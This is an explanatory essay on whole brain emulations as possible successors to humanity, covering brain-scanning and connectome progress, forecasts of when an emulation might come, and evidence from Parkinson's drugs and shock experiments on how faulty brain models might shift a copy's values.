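# Whole brain emulations as successors to humanity: their values and capacities compared with those of humans and engineered AI

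## What a brain emulation is and why it might succeed us

A whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Engineers would make one by scanning the brain in fine detail and building a working software model from the scan. Nobody has done this for a human being, or in full for any animal. If it worked, the program would have the person's memories, skills and opinions, and it could run faster than a brain and exist in thousands of copies. Some writers expect such copies to outnumber and outcompete biological humans, and so to succeed them. What the future is like would then depend a good deal on what the copies want and can do.

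Earlier writers called the process "uploading". The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about its social consequences since 1994, calls the copies "ems", short for brain emulations.

### Running old software on a new machine

The word "emulation" comes from computing. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson explained it to the science journalist Horgan with the example of moving a program from an old computer to a new one. One method is to watch the program run, guess how it works, and write a similar one. The other is to write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged. The emulator's author has to know the old machine well but doesn't need to know how the program works.

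The Visual6502 group did something close to this with the processor from an early Atari games console. They dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the wiring of its 3,510 transistors. The simulated chip they built from that map runs Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, then applied standard neuroscience methods to the simulation to see whether they would explain a machine that engineers already understand. In one test they removed transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. A few transistors stopped only one game when removed, but each does a small job, such as part of an addition, that isn't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey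 Kong transistor". The methods found plenty of structure but never recovered the account of the chip that an engineering student learns, even though the simulation ran the games.

A chip is much easier to emulate than a brain, because it has one type of transistor, whose behaviour engineers already knew exactly, whereas a brain has hundreds of types of neuron, all of them noisy. But the same strategy applies to both. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares it to porting software, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it is written in. In a brain, the behaviour of the cells corresponds to that language.

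Whole brain emulation has three requirements. Scans must record the location, type and connections of each cell in one particular brain. Models must describe how each type of cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. Computers must be powerful and cheap enough to run all the cell models together.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) cautions that the plan still requires some understanding of the brain, because researchers must know which details matter before they can decide what to scan. It also notes that the plan assumes researchers can safely ignore details below some level, much as a programmer writing an ordinary emulator ignores the voltages behind the ones and zeros. If the brain has no such level, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible.

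### Emulation and imitation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of a system's behavior at some chosen level of detail, from a simulation, which reproduces only the outward results. A program might behave like a person because of different internal causes, in which case they would call it a simulation.

They define simulation and emulation formally. Let x(t) be the brain's state at time t and I its inputs. The state changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a second rule g turns the state into outputs, O(t) = g(x(t)). A program has its own state X(t) and rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, its outputs match the brain's within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

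Probably no program could meet this standard for a brain over any long period. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial error grows until the copy behaves differently from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, which requires only that the program's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulation that passes does something the original might have done. Fidelity is then how closely an emulation's behaviour matches what the original person would have done over a stated period, because a copy that is accurate for an hour may not stay accurate for a year.

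An emulation and an imitation behave differently when something unexpected happens. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical language model that has learned from someone's diary. It would reproduce the diarist's style and views. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none.

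Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish a program that behaves like a human from one that behaves like a particular human, and only the second can carry over anyone's values. Whether the program is conscious and whether it is the same person as the original are, for them, two further questions. Hanson's economic arguments don't depend on the answer to either, because an employer who hires an emulated lawyer needs only the behaviour.

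### Three kinds of machine mind

The nearest thing to a working brain emulation is a model of a fruit fly's brain that a Berkeley group published in 2024. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes the model, which uses the actual wiring of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons. When the researchers fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons, activity spread through the network in patterns that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model reproduced one feeding behavior and one grooming behavior, but not flight, learning or courtship, and most of the simulated brain stayed inactive throughout.

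Engineered AI is AI that people design or train without copying a brain. The large language models behind today's chatbots are the familiar example. They can finish a sentence as a person would, but Schons compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without a bird's feathers or flapping wings.

Brain-inspired AI, also called neuromorphic AI, borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying any person. An early example is the perceptron, a simple network of artificial neurons from the 1950s. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, grouped it with other attempts to imitate the structure of nervous systems, and thought such networks were best at the kind of learning slugs can do. Brain-inspired AI is hard to separate from engineered AI, since language models are also networks of artificial neurons and distant descendants of the perceptron. Emulations are much easier to distinguish, because only an emulation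 starts out with the memories and values of a particular person.

### From "mind children" to the age of em

Speculation about minds outliving their brains goes back at least to the 1920s, but the idea of machines as humanity's heirs owes most to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Most of the heirs he imagined were engineered robots rather than emulations. In *After Life*, adapted from the book, engineers improve these "artificial progeny" step by step, and uploading is a way for people to keep up with them. Moravec pictures a robot surgeon that models a conscious patient's brain one thin layer at a time, checks each model against the living tissue and then removes the tissue. The patient wakes in a machine with a speed control. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) still expected intelligent machines to "share our goals and values", and welcomed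 them as children who would outdo their parents.

In a 1994 essay, Hanson supposed that intelligence would prove very hard to program, so people would learn to copy brains before they learned to design minds. He was most interested in the fact that a copy of a trained worker needs no upbringing or schooling. The population of emulations could then grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them, and the values of those most willing to make copies would spread with the copies.

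Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap addressed the engineering. It grew out of a May 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the participants, including Hanson, deliberately set aside economics, ethics and the philosophy of mind to discuss what emulation would require in scanning, modelling and computing. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) developed his 1994 scenario at book length. He has never presented it as certain. He told Horgan that it has at least a one in a hundred chance of happening, which he considers enough to justify a book.

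The assumption that emulations will come before engineered AI looks far weaker now than it did in 1994. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, estimates that human-level engineered AI is probably five to ten years away and that there is little chance of a human emulation by then. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson defends his scenario against the objection that AI will arrive first. He argues that emulations would still find plenty of work unless a single team invents a machine that can do everything, and that much of his analysis would hold even if emulations earned only a tenth of the world's income. If he is wrong, emulations would arrive in a world that engineered AI already runs, and their chances of inheriting anything would depend on that AI.

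### Outnumbering, outcompeting, replacing

Talk of emulations "succeeding" humanity conflates three different outcomes. The first is that emulations might outnumber us. In 1994 Hanson thought that billions of uploads could live and work in a single high-rise building, given enough power and cooling, and he told readers who did not want to be copied to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

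Emulations might outcompete us by doing the same work for less, until people can no longer live by their labour. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said that wages would fall close to the cost of running an emulation's hardware, far below what a human needs to survive. People would have to live on shares, land or patents, and those who had none might or might not receive charity. A critique of *The Age of Em* at Econlib (2016) objected that only about 2 per cent of the book concerns the biological humans in this position.

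Emulations might instead replace us, leaving no biological humans. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a *New Yorker* review of *Mind Children*, Leithauser (1989) quotes Moravec's forecast that "our DNA will find itself out of a job". Leithauser saw that the species could vanish without anyone dying in the usual sense, if each person became immortal by moving into a machine.

One of these outcomes can happen without the others. Humans who had lost every job could still grow richer if they owned part of the firms that lend to emulations, which is roughly what Hanson advised. Emulations might replace humans without competing with them, if people chose one by one to upload. A large population of emulations would have little say over the future if humans kept the property and the votes, though Hanson noted that "one man, one vote" would need rethinking once a voter could make copies.

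### Why a human starting point may not be enough

A person's values are the aims they have and would endorse on reflection, as their choices and judgements show. Hanson uses the word more broadly, for all preferences, desires and moral convictions, so he would count a compulsive worker's craving for work even if the worker wished to be rid of it. Capacities are what a mind can do, including its skill, memory and ability to learn. For a program, they also include its running speed and the number of copies it can make. An emulation might have exactly the same values as the person it was copied from, but capacities that no person has ever had.

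Much of the worry about advanced AI is that developers cannot yet be sure what a system will end up aiming at, and a very capable system with the wrong aims could do enormous harm. Emulations seem to avoid this problem. Hanson told Horgan that they would inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code that evolution gave humans", and so would want mostly what humans want. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that an emulation would be "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI, in a sense". AGI is AI of human-level generality, and it is aligned if its aims fit with human aims.

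One concern about brain emulations is that they could inherit human flaws. *Whole brain emulation*, a short profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel. A perfectly faithful copy would keep those traits, and it might think a thousand times faster than anyone who could restrain it.

Emulations also might not stay much like the people they came from, or like people in general. The critique at Econlib goes furthest, predicting little practical difference between emulations and other AI. Differences from humans could arise in four ways. First, copying may be imperfect. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares small errors in the brain's update rules, by which activity and chemistry change its connections and so produce learning and memory, to the effects of taking a drug for years. Second, selection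 may favour unusual people. Hanson argues that the few who were able and willing to work for the lowest wages would soon supply most of the copies. Third, a copy clan, meaning all the emulations descended from one scanned person, may have more mutual trust and common purpose than any human family has had. Fourth, emulations may change after they start running, perhaps beginning by putting off the onset of boredom, an alteration Moravec expected people to make to themselves early on.

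## How a brain would be copied and how far the work has got

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which signal to one another across roughly 170 trillion junctions called synapses. To emulate someone, researchers would have to preserve the brain, image it in enough detail to see every synapse, trace the wiring, identify each neuron's type, fit a model to each neuron, and run the models together with a body. So far, researchers have tried these steps on small animals and small pieces of tissue.

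### Turning a brain into pictures

The work starts with chemicals that harden the brain and hold its cells and proteins in place. A well-preserved brain keeps its fine structure for as long as the imaging takes, which may be years. Preservation fails if the tissue starts to decay before the chemicals reach it, or if the chemicals warp the cells or wash out molecules that turn out to matter. Preservation also stops all brain activity, so researchers have to record how the neurons behave beforehand or infer it from the dead tissue.

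Seeing individual synapses requires a resolution of about 15 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Electron microscopes can resolve finer detail than that, but only in very thin layers. *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, from Britain's public research funder, UKRI, describes how one team imaged a fly's nervous system, which is the size of a poppy seed. They cut it into 66 pieces. Over a year, using seven electron microscopes, they repeatedly scanned the surface of each piece and shaved off a layer about one ten-thousandth the width of a hair.

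Other teams slice the tissue before imaging it, so a torn or missing slice interrupts the tracing of every neuron that passes through it. E11 Bio (2025), a nonprofit that develops brain-mapping tools, points out that nobody has yet traced neurons through a cube of sliced tissue measuring a full millimetre on each side. A mouse brain would require tracing about 500 such cubes, and a human brain more than a million.

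Expansion microscopy swells the tissue instead. Technicians soak it in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, then add water, which enlarges it to about twenty times its width. An ordinary light microscope can't distinguish objects less than about 200 nanometres apart, but it can pick out synapses in the swollen tissue. The gel may stretch the tissue unevenly, so that neighbouring blocks no longer line up, and the treatment is less effective on some tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the tough outer skin of worms often keeps the labelling chemicals out.

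Either method would take an enormous number of microscopes. According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume. For expansion microscopy, the best guide is LICONN, the most advanced version for tracing every cell. It took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre on a standard microscope. Faster microscopes collect data 56 times as quickly, but too coarsely to trace every cell. The table's lower figures for expansion microscopy assume that engineers can combine these faster microscopes with LICONN's tissue preparation.

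| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy |
|---|---|---|
| What the images show | Cell shapes in greyscale | Cell shapes, plus selected proteins in colour |
| Microscope-years for one human brain | About 240,000 | About 900,000 now; about 16,000 with faster microscopes |
| Rough cost of imaging | $100 billion | $4 billion with faster microscopes |

Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) also compared the two approaches in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*. They concluded that a map of a mouse brain could soon be feasible and that a map of a human brain is further off.

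At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a human brain divides into about 10^21 cubes, so the raw images would fill at least 10^21 bytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate two to almost three times as much. The wiring information that researchers want from those images would fill perhaps a few petabytes, or a few millionths of the total.

All of these methods destroy the brain. Functional MRI works on living people but can't resolve anything much smaller than a tenth of a millimetre. Two-photon microscopes can resolve details a hundred times finer in living tissue, but only to a depth of about a millimetre, because tissue scatters light. Scanning deeper tissue in that detail requires taking the brain apart. A person who wanted an emulation would therefore have to give up their biological brain, and nobody could repeat a failed scan.

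### From pictures to a running model

Software follows each neuron through the images and marks where it meets others, producing a wiring diagram, or connectome. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces or fuses two neurons into one. Fused neurons would give an emulation connections that the person never had.

People correct these errors by hand, and until recently this was by far the most expensive part of the job. Schons says that checking a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes and that a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. E11 Bio notes that researchers in one landmark study needed more than a million manual corrections to trace about 1,500 mouse neurons. An earlier E11 Bio estimate (2024) for producing a mouse connectome with electron microscopes was about $300 million for imaging, $800 million for computer processing, and between $7 billion and $21 billion for proofreading.

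Proofreading is quickly getting cheaper. Google's PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, rejects joins that look biologically implausible. Schons credits it with cutting human proofreading by a factor of about 80. E11 Bio makes each cell produce its own combination of proteins, so that neighbouring neurons show up in different colours. Only living cells can make proteins, so a human subject would presumably need this treatment before death. Recent projects on small animals have cost about $100 per neuron, but mapping a human connectome for a billion dollars would require cutting that to about one cent.

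A wiring diagram also leaves out much of the chemistry. Different receptor proteins can change what a synapse does, but they look the same under an electron microscope. Expansion microscopy can distinguish them with fluorescent antibodies, usually four to six kinds in each round of imaging. If the team fails to stain for a molecule that turns out to matter, it can't do so later, so any sensible project would practise on whole mouse brains first.

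An experiment on worms shows how much the chemistry can matter. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how Randi's group used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and measured the effect on other neurons, across 23,433 pairs. The signals often travelled differently than the wiring diagram predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with.

The next task is to fit a model to each neuron. Many researchers use a "leaky integrate-and-fire" model, in which a neuron adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that the wiring diagram enters such models as a matrix A, in which the entry A_ij counts the synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if they inhibit. The matrix doesn't contain the exact strength or delay of any synapse, or the electrical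 properties of any cell. Surprisingly, the Berkeley group's model of the fly's brain worked even though they gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection to w × A_ij, where w is a single number that they found by trial and error.

Better models need recordings from living brains, and those are scarce. The best recordings of the worm cover about half of its 300 neurons, for a few minutes at a time. Researchers can record about a million of the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. In humans, they can record only tiny volumes of the brain, and only in hospital patients. Many different settings of a model often fit even good recordings, and the model may behave differently under each setting in situations that nobody recorded. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that full recordings of mammalian brains will remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. They plan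 to learn how structure predicts behaviour in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then apply this to larger brains, though nobody knows yet whether that will work.

Finally, the model needs a real or virtual body to supply its sensory input and carry out its movements. Researchers can then compare its behaviour with the original animal's. But the software controlling the body may generate so much of this behaviour that a poor brain model looks like a good one.

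### A brain that can learn

A brain's connections change as it works. A synapse can strengthen or weaken for less than a second or for hours, and neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones over days and weeks. Most brain models keep the connections and their strengths fixed as they were at the moment of death.

A human emulation with fixed connections might understand a question and begin to answer it, but it would form no lasting memories, and its behaviour would probably stay plausible for only seconds or minutes. Whether such a program counts as an emulation depends partly on the definition. In the website summary of their report, Zanichelli and colleagues include nearly all the neurons and an accurate wiring diagram among the requirements for a "minimal brain emulation", but they don't include learning, which an emulation would need to hold a job or keep a friendship.

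To make an emulation learn, researchers need to know the rules by which a brain changes as it learns, and these are hard to measure. Ideally, they would image a synapse before and after the animal learns something, but electron and expansion microscopy destroy the tissue, so they can image it only once. Methods that can watch living tissue for hours are too coarse to show the many molecules that learning depends on. Sleep, stress, hormones and common drugs also alter learning.

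Researchers could get round this by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating many similar ones in different ways, preserving each at a different moment, and inferring the rule from the snapshots. A million such measurements might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than the optimistic estimate for scanning a whole brain. Nobody knows how many measurements it would take, or whether neurons in a dish follow the same rules as neurons in a brain. The main alternative is to simulate synapses molecule by molecule, but with current methods each measurement would cost at least a thousand times as much.

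If most of the differences between people lie in their wiring, the problem is easier, because researchers would have to work out the rules only once, with adjustments for each person's genes. But errors in the rules would build up as an emulation learned, and could slowly change its character and values.

### Worms and flies

The roundworm *C. elegans* has had a published wiring diagram since 1986, and sceptics often ask why nobody has emulated it in forty years. Schons answers that the worm is harder to study than its size suggests. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, which makes individual neurons hard to track, and the best recordings of a freely moving worm cover less than a third of its neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age.

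OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a virtual worm that crawls, but its simulation sent signals only from the nervous system to the body. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, added sensory feedback. It models 136 neurons in fine detail and a body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards a chemical source as a real worm does. When its makers removed the synapses, it could no longer move forward properly, so its movement depended partly on the network. However, they had tested their cell models directly against only five real neurons, and they chose the synapse settings to reproduce the activity they wanted. BAAIWorm doesn't learn, and it isn't a copy of any particular worm.

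Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks predicted neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The results suggest that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

The most publicised result of 2026 was a virtual fly. In March, the San Francisco startup Eon Systems released a video of it walking towards food, stopping to clean dust from its antennae, and eating. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The team connected the Berkeley brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the software then reads a few neurons that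 carry commands out of the brain, such as "turn" or "go forward". The body moves for 15 milliseconds, and the cycle repeats.

Eon set by hand how strongly those neurons affect the body. The company calls the visual activity in its video "decorative" because it has little effect on behaviour, and says learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video can't show whether the brain model is any good. NeuroMechFly's own controllers could already make the body walk and groom. In a real fly, a command like "go forward" is turned into leg movements by about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord. Eon simulated none of them. A short script that made the body groom when dusty, eat when it tasted sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video.

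A team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington made a similar point with an experiment. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, they attached a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained a network to translate between them, and the fly walked. This shows that realistic walking is very weak evidence of a realistic brain, though it isn't an exact test of Eon's system, because Brunton's team trained the link between brain and body while Eon says it chose its link by hand. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that Eon's result was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Shiu also led the work on the Berkeley model and is a co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, which discloses his stake in Eon.

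One better test would be to replace the fly's wiring with random wiring and see whether the behaviour gets worse. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, wants researchers to check activity inside the model against known patterns in real flies, as well as the final behaviour. Eon's demonstration did show that a whole-brain model and a virtual body can run together in a loop, which is useful engineering.

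In September 2026, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) supplied some of what Eon's fly lacked. It maps the brain and nerve cord of one male fly, with about 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections, so researchers can now follow a signal from the eyes to the neurons that drive the legs. The map is not a running model, but within days people on social media were showing the "fly brain" playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. The Beat Saber demonstration's creator said it had learned a single track and couldn't play others. In several other demonstrations, most of the performance came from a flexible program trained on top of the wiring.

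### Fish, mice and people

Zebrafish larvae may be more informative than flies, because their brains are transparent. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva while it performed tasks, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons reported that the team expected to finish the wiring diagram in 2026. With both kinds of data from one animal, they can test directly how well wiring predicts activity.

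Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. The largest detailed map covers about a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, with 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and the team that made it has proofread only a small part. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health started a programme called BRAIN CONNECTS with 11 grants, worth $150 million over five years according to NINDS's *NIH BRAIN Initiative launches projects*. The programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the equipment for a complete map by 2033.

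The Wellcome Trust's 2023 report estimated that a full map of the mouse brain could take up to 17 years. MIT's McGovern Institute cites researchers who expect 10 to 15. Schons thinks that PATHFINDER, protein barcodes and expansion microscopy could make the map possible in five years for $100 million, although elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost of a first map in the low hundreds of millions.

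The largest map of human brain tissue at this resolution also covers about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Its makers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. A group at Fudan University has simulated 86 billion simple neurons on a supercomputer, for about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of normal speed. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers and gave each neuron far fewer synapses than a real one has. The simulation shows that computers can handle that number of neurons, but it is not an emulation of any person's brain.

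### When a human emulation might come

Schons expects a convincing emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years, if someone spends about $100 million. If that succeeds, he thinks a mouse could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these budgets and dates optimistic. Costs could be ten times higher, the mouse could take ten years longer, and the human 20 to 50 years longer. His budget for the human emulation is lower than the $100 billion he gives for mapping one human brain at today's prices, so it depends on costs continuing to fall.

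The Allen Institute gave similar dates in May 2026, but it drew on the report that Schons led, which one of the institute's scientists co-wrote, so its forecast isn't independent. The weakest assumption behind these dates is that there will be enough money and people. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

Opinions differ more on how much AI could change the schedule. Schons doubts that it will transform the timeline, because the process has dozens of interdependent steps, chemistry limits the speed of many of them, and some of the skill comes only from years of laboratory work.

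But if AI systems better than any human scientist took over the research, with about $10 billion for equipment, proofreading would cost almost nothing. Neurons in dishes would still take one to three months to mature, and the AI would still have to test the whole process on mice before trying it on a person. Preparing a human brain chemically would take several weeks, however many machines worked at once. These steps would take about six months if everything worked the first time, and more likely over a year. A human emulation could then arrive much sooner than the late 2040s, but engineered AI would already be doing the science.

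All of Schons's dates are for a generic brain. Researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many individuals, so he expects the first human emulation will not have any particular person's memories or personality. Copying a specific person would be a further step, and he gives no date for it.

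## What a copied brain would keep of a person's values

Someone who is honest, fond of risk or devoted to her children still has those values after a night's sleep, so something in her brain must store them when she isn't using them. The obvious candidate is its physical structure, meaning which neurons connect, how strongly, and with what chemistry. If so, a copy of that structure has the same values, and nobody needs to write them down or even know what they are. The copy would keep even desires that no longer serve any purpose, as Hanson pointed out to Horgan.

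In the notation introduced earlier, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), a brain's next state depends on its present state x, its inputs I and the rule f. The scan supplies only the starting state, so the argument also assumes that the program's rule and inputs are close enough to the original brain's for the copy to go on valuing what the original valued. Many of the original brain's inputs came from a body.

A copy could share a woman's values without repeating her every word, as long as it made the same kinds of choices about as often as she would. Brains are noisy, and nobody's loyalty to a friend depends on the exact timing of one neuron's firing. The copy must also keep those values for as long as its work lasts, which could be an hour if it answers one legal question or years if it runs a company. Zanichelli and colleagues rate emulations on one scale for personality and on another for learning, which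 runs from seconds through days to years. They treat how faithful an emulation is as a separate question from whether a program counts as an emulation at all.

### The comparison with drugs

The main reason for doubt is the rule f. Its fast part, which covers how a neuron responds to signals within milliseconds, seems robust, since people who lose a good deal of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. Its slow part, the update rules, depends on a lot of molecular machinery that small chemical changes can disturb. For example, benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of new memories, and antidepressants that act on serotonin alter emotional responses.

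An emulation with slightly wrong update rules can be compared to a person who has spent years on a drug. It probably wouldn't talk nonsense. It would be recognisable and have all the old memories, but it would learn differently and slowly develop a different temperament. A larger error might push it into states that no living brain can reach, and experience with drugs would then be no guide.

People who make this comparison sometimes also cite COMT, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. A common variant changes a single amino acid in the enzyme and supposedly changes how its carriers think. This is weak support, because researchers in the 1990s and 2000s linked many single genes to psychological traits, usually in samples of a few hundred people, and many of those links shrank or vanished in larger samples. Evidence from drugs is better, because doctors can start a drug, raise the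 dose, stop it and observe the effects.

### Gambling and Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease kills neurons that make dopamine, which the brain uses to control movement and to learn from rewards. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the same receptors. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson’s Disease* (2019), a clinical review, describes Ms. A, a conscientious patient who had never gambled much and allowed herself $40 a trip. Four to six months after she started the agonist pramipexole, her casino visits became longer and more frequent. Over the next two years her doctors quadrupled the dose, and she gambled away $1 million, some of it from the family business. She also ate compulsively, though she no longer enjoyed even her favourite dishes. She knew her behaviour was wrong and felt as if someone had programmed her to do it. Within 10 to 14 days of stopping the drug,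 she felt like herself again. When she later tried another agonist, similar behaviour returned.

Larger studies have found more cases like hers. In the DOMINION study, interviewers assessed 3,090 treated patients in the United States and Canada for compulsive gambling, buying, eating and sexual behaviour. Of the patients taking an agonist, 17.1 per cent had at least one of these disorders, compared with 6.9 per cent of the others. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found a similar difference among 470 patients in Luxembourg, 15.4 per cent compared with 6.9 per cent.

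Those figures describe patients at one moment, but the risk accumulates over time. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol, 2019) reports on patients whom specialists interviewed every year for up to five years. Among those who began without a disorder, an estimated 51.5 per cent of agonist users developed one within five years, compared with 12.4 per cent of those who never took an agonist. Higher doses and longer treatment each raised the risk.

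None of these studies assigned the drugs at random, so the disease itself might cause the compulsive behaviour. But *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* (2013) compared 168 newly diagnosed patients who had not yet taken any medication with 143 healthy people. On a short questionnaire, 18.5 per cent of the patients and 20.3 per cent of the healthy group reported symptoms. *Assessing impulse control behaviors in early Parkinson’s disease* (Zhu, Gan and colleagues, 2023) also found similar rates in the two groups. Its sample was larger but came from the same research project, so it isn't independent confirmation. Compulsive behaviour also appears in some people who take agonists for restless legs or a pituitary tumour. Together with the effect of dose and cases like Ms. A's, this evidence strongly suggests that the drugs are a cause.

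Recovery is often slower or less complete than her story suggests. In Corvol's data the disorders faded gradually after patients stopped the agonist. Barone, Antonini and colleagues followed about a thousand Italian patients for *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease* (2019) and found that roughly a tenth developed a disorder each year while another tenth recovered from one. However, *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, by Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues, found that most affected patients still had a disorder at follow-up. Some patients can't easily give up the drugs because withdrawal causes anxiety, panic attacks and cravings.

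It is debatable whether any of this counts as a change of values. If a person's values are what she would endorse on reflection, Ms. A's may never have changed, since she disapproved of her gambling throughout. *The Role of Self-Awareness and Cognitive Dysfunction in Parkinson’s Disease* gives this reading some support. It compared 17 patients with an active disorder to 17 without one, and the affected patients understood their own behaviour at least as well. This is only modest comfort, because Ms. A's family business still closed. If emulations ran much of the world, other people would have to live with the consequences of the emulations' actions, even if the emulations later disapproved of what they had done.

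Milder cases are harder to classify. Marín-Lahoz, Pagonabarraga and colleagues (2018), in *Parkinson's Disease*, note that some patients welcome the change because they feel more creative or productive. Such a patient's answer about whether her values have changed may depend on whether she is on the drug when asked. An emulation with a faulty update rule has no equivalent of being off the drug unless somebody notices the fault.

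The Parkinson's evidence shows what could go wrong better than it shows how likely that is. At any one time, more than four in five of the agonist users in DOMINION had no disorder, so disturbing dopamine signalling doesn't reliably change what people do. But doctors choose doses that patients can tolerate, and nobody has selected a neuron model's errors that way. Vulnerability is also higher in people who are young or seek novelty, or who have a family history of gambling or alcohol problems. The same modelling error might hardly affect one emulated person and ruin another, so success with the first few people would not guarantee success with the next.

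### The price of an electric shock

Willingness to hurt a stranger for money is closer to most people's idea of a value than compulsive gambling is. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) tested whether single doses of two common drugs would change this willingness in healthy volunteers.

The experimenters first found a level of electric shock that each volunteer felt as mildly painful. The volunteer then made 172 choices between different amounts of money and numbers of shocks. In some of them the volunteer would receive the shocks, and in others an anonymous stranger would. At the end a computer picked one choice and carried it out, so the stakes were real. Leaving out a correction for people's dislike of losses, the researchers modelled the choices as

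ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money on offer, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and ΔV is how attractive the volunteer finds the offer. The number κ measures aversion to harm. Someone with a κ of zero would accept any number of shocks for a profit. Each volunteer had one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's. An offer is just acceptable when Δm/Δs = κ/(1 − κ), which gives a price per shock.

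In the first study, 89 people took either a placebo or citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin. Those on the placebo wanted about 35p to accept a shock themselves and 44p to give one to the stranger. Those on citalopram wanted 60p and 73p, and they gave the stranger about 35 fewer shocks over the session. In the second study, 86 people took either a placebo or levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. Those on the placebo wanted more money to shock the stranger than to be shocked themselves. Those on levodopa did not reliably want more, and they gave the stranger about ten more shocks than the placebo group did. Neither drug changed how much the shocks hurt.

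The citalopram result is more convincing than the levodopa result. The effect of citalopram was large, and larger in people who received a higher dose for their body weight. The levodopa result was barely statistically significant, and a direct comparison found no reliable difference between the drugs in their effect on people's concern for the stranger relative to themselves. Earlier work on serotonin fits the citalopram finding. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, a review, describes experiments in which lowering people's serotonin removed their normal tendency to hold back when they expected something unpleasant, although researchers still disagree about why.

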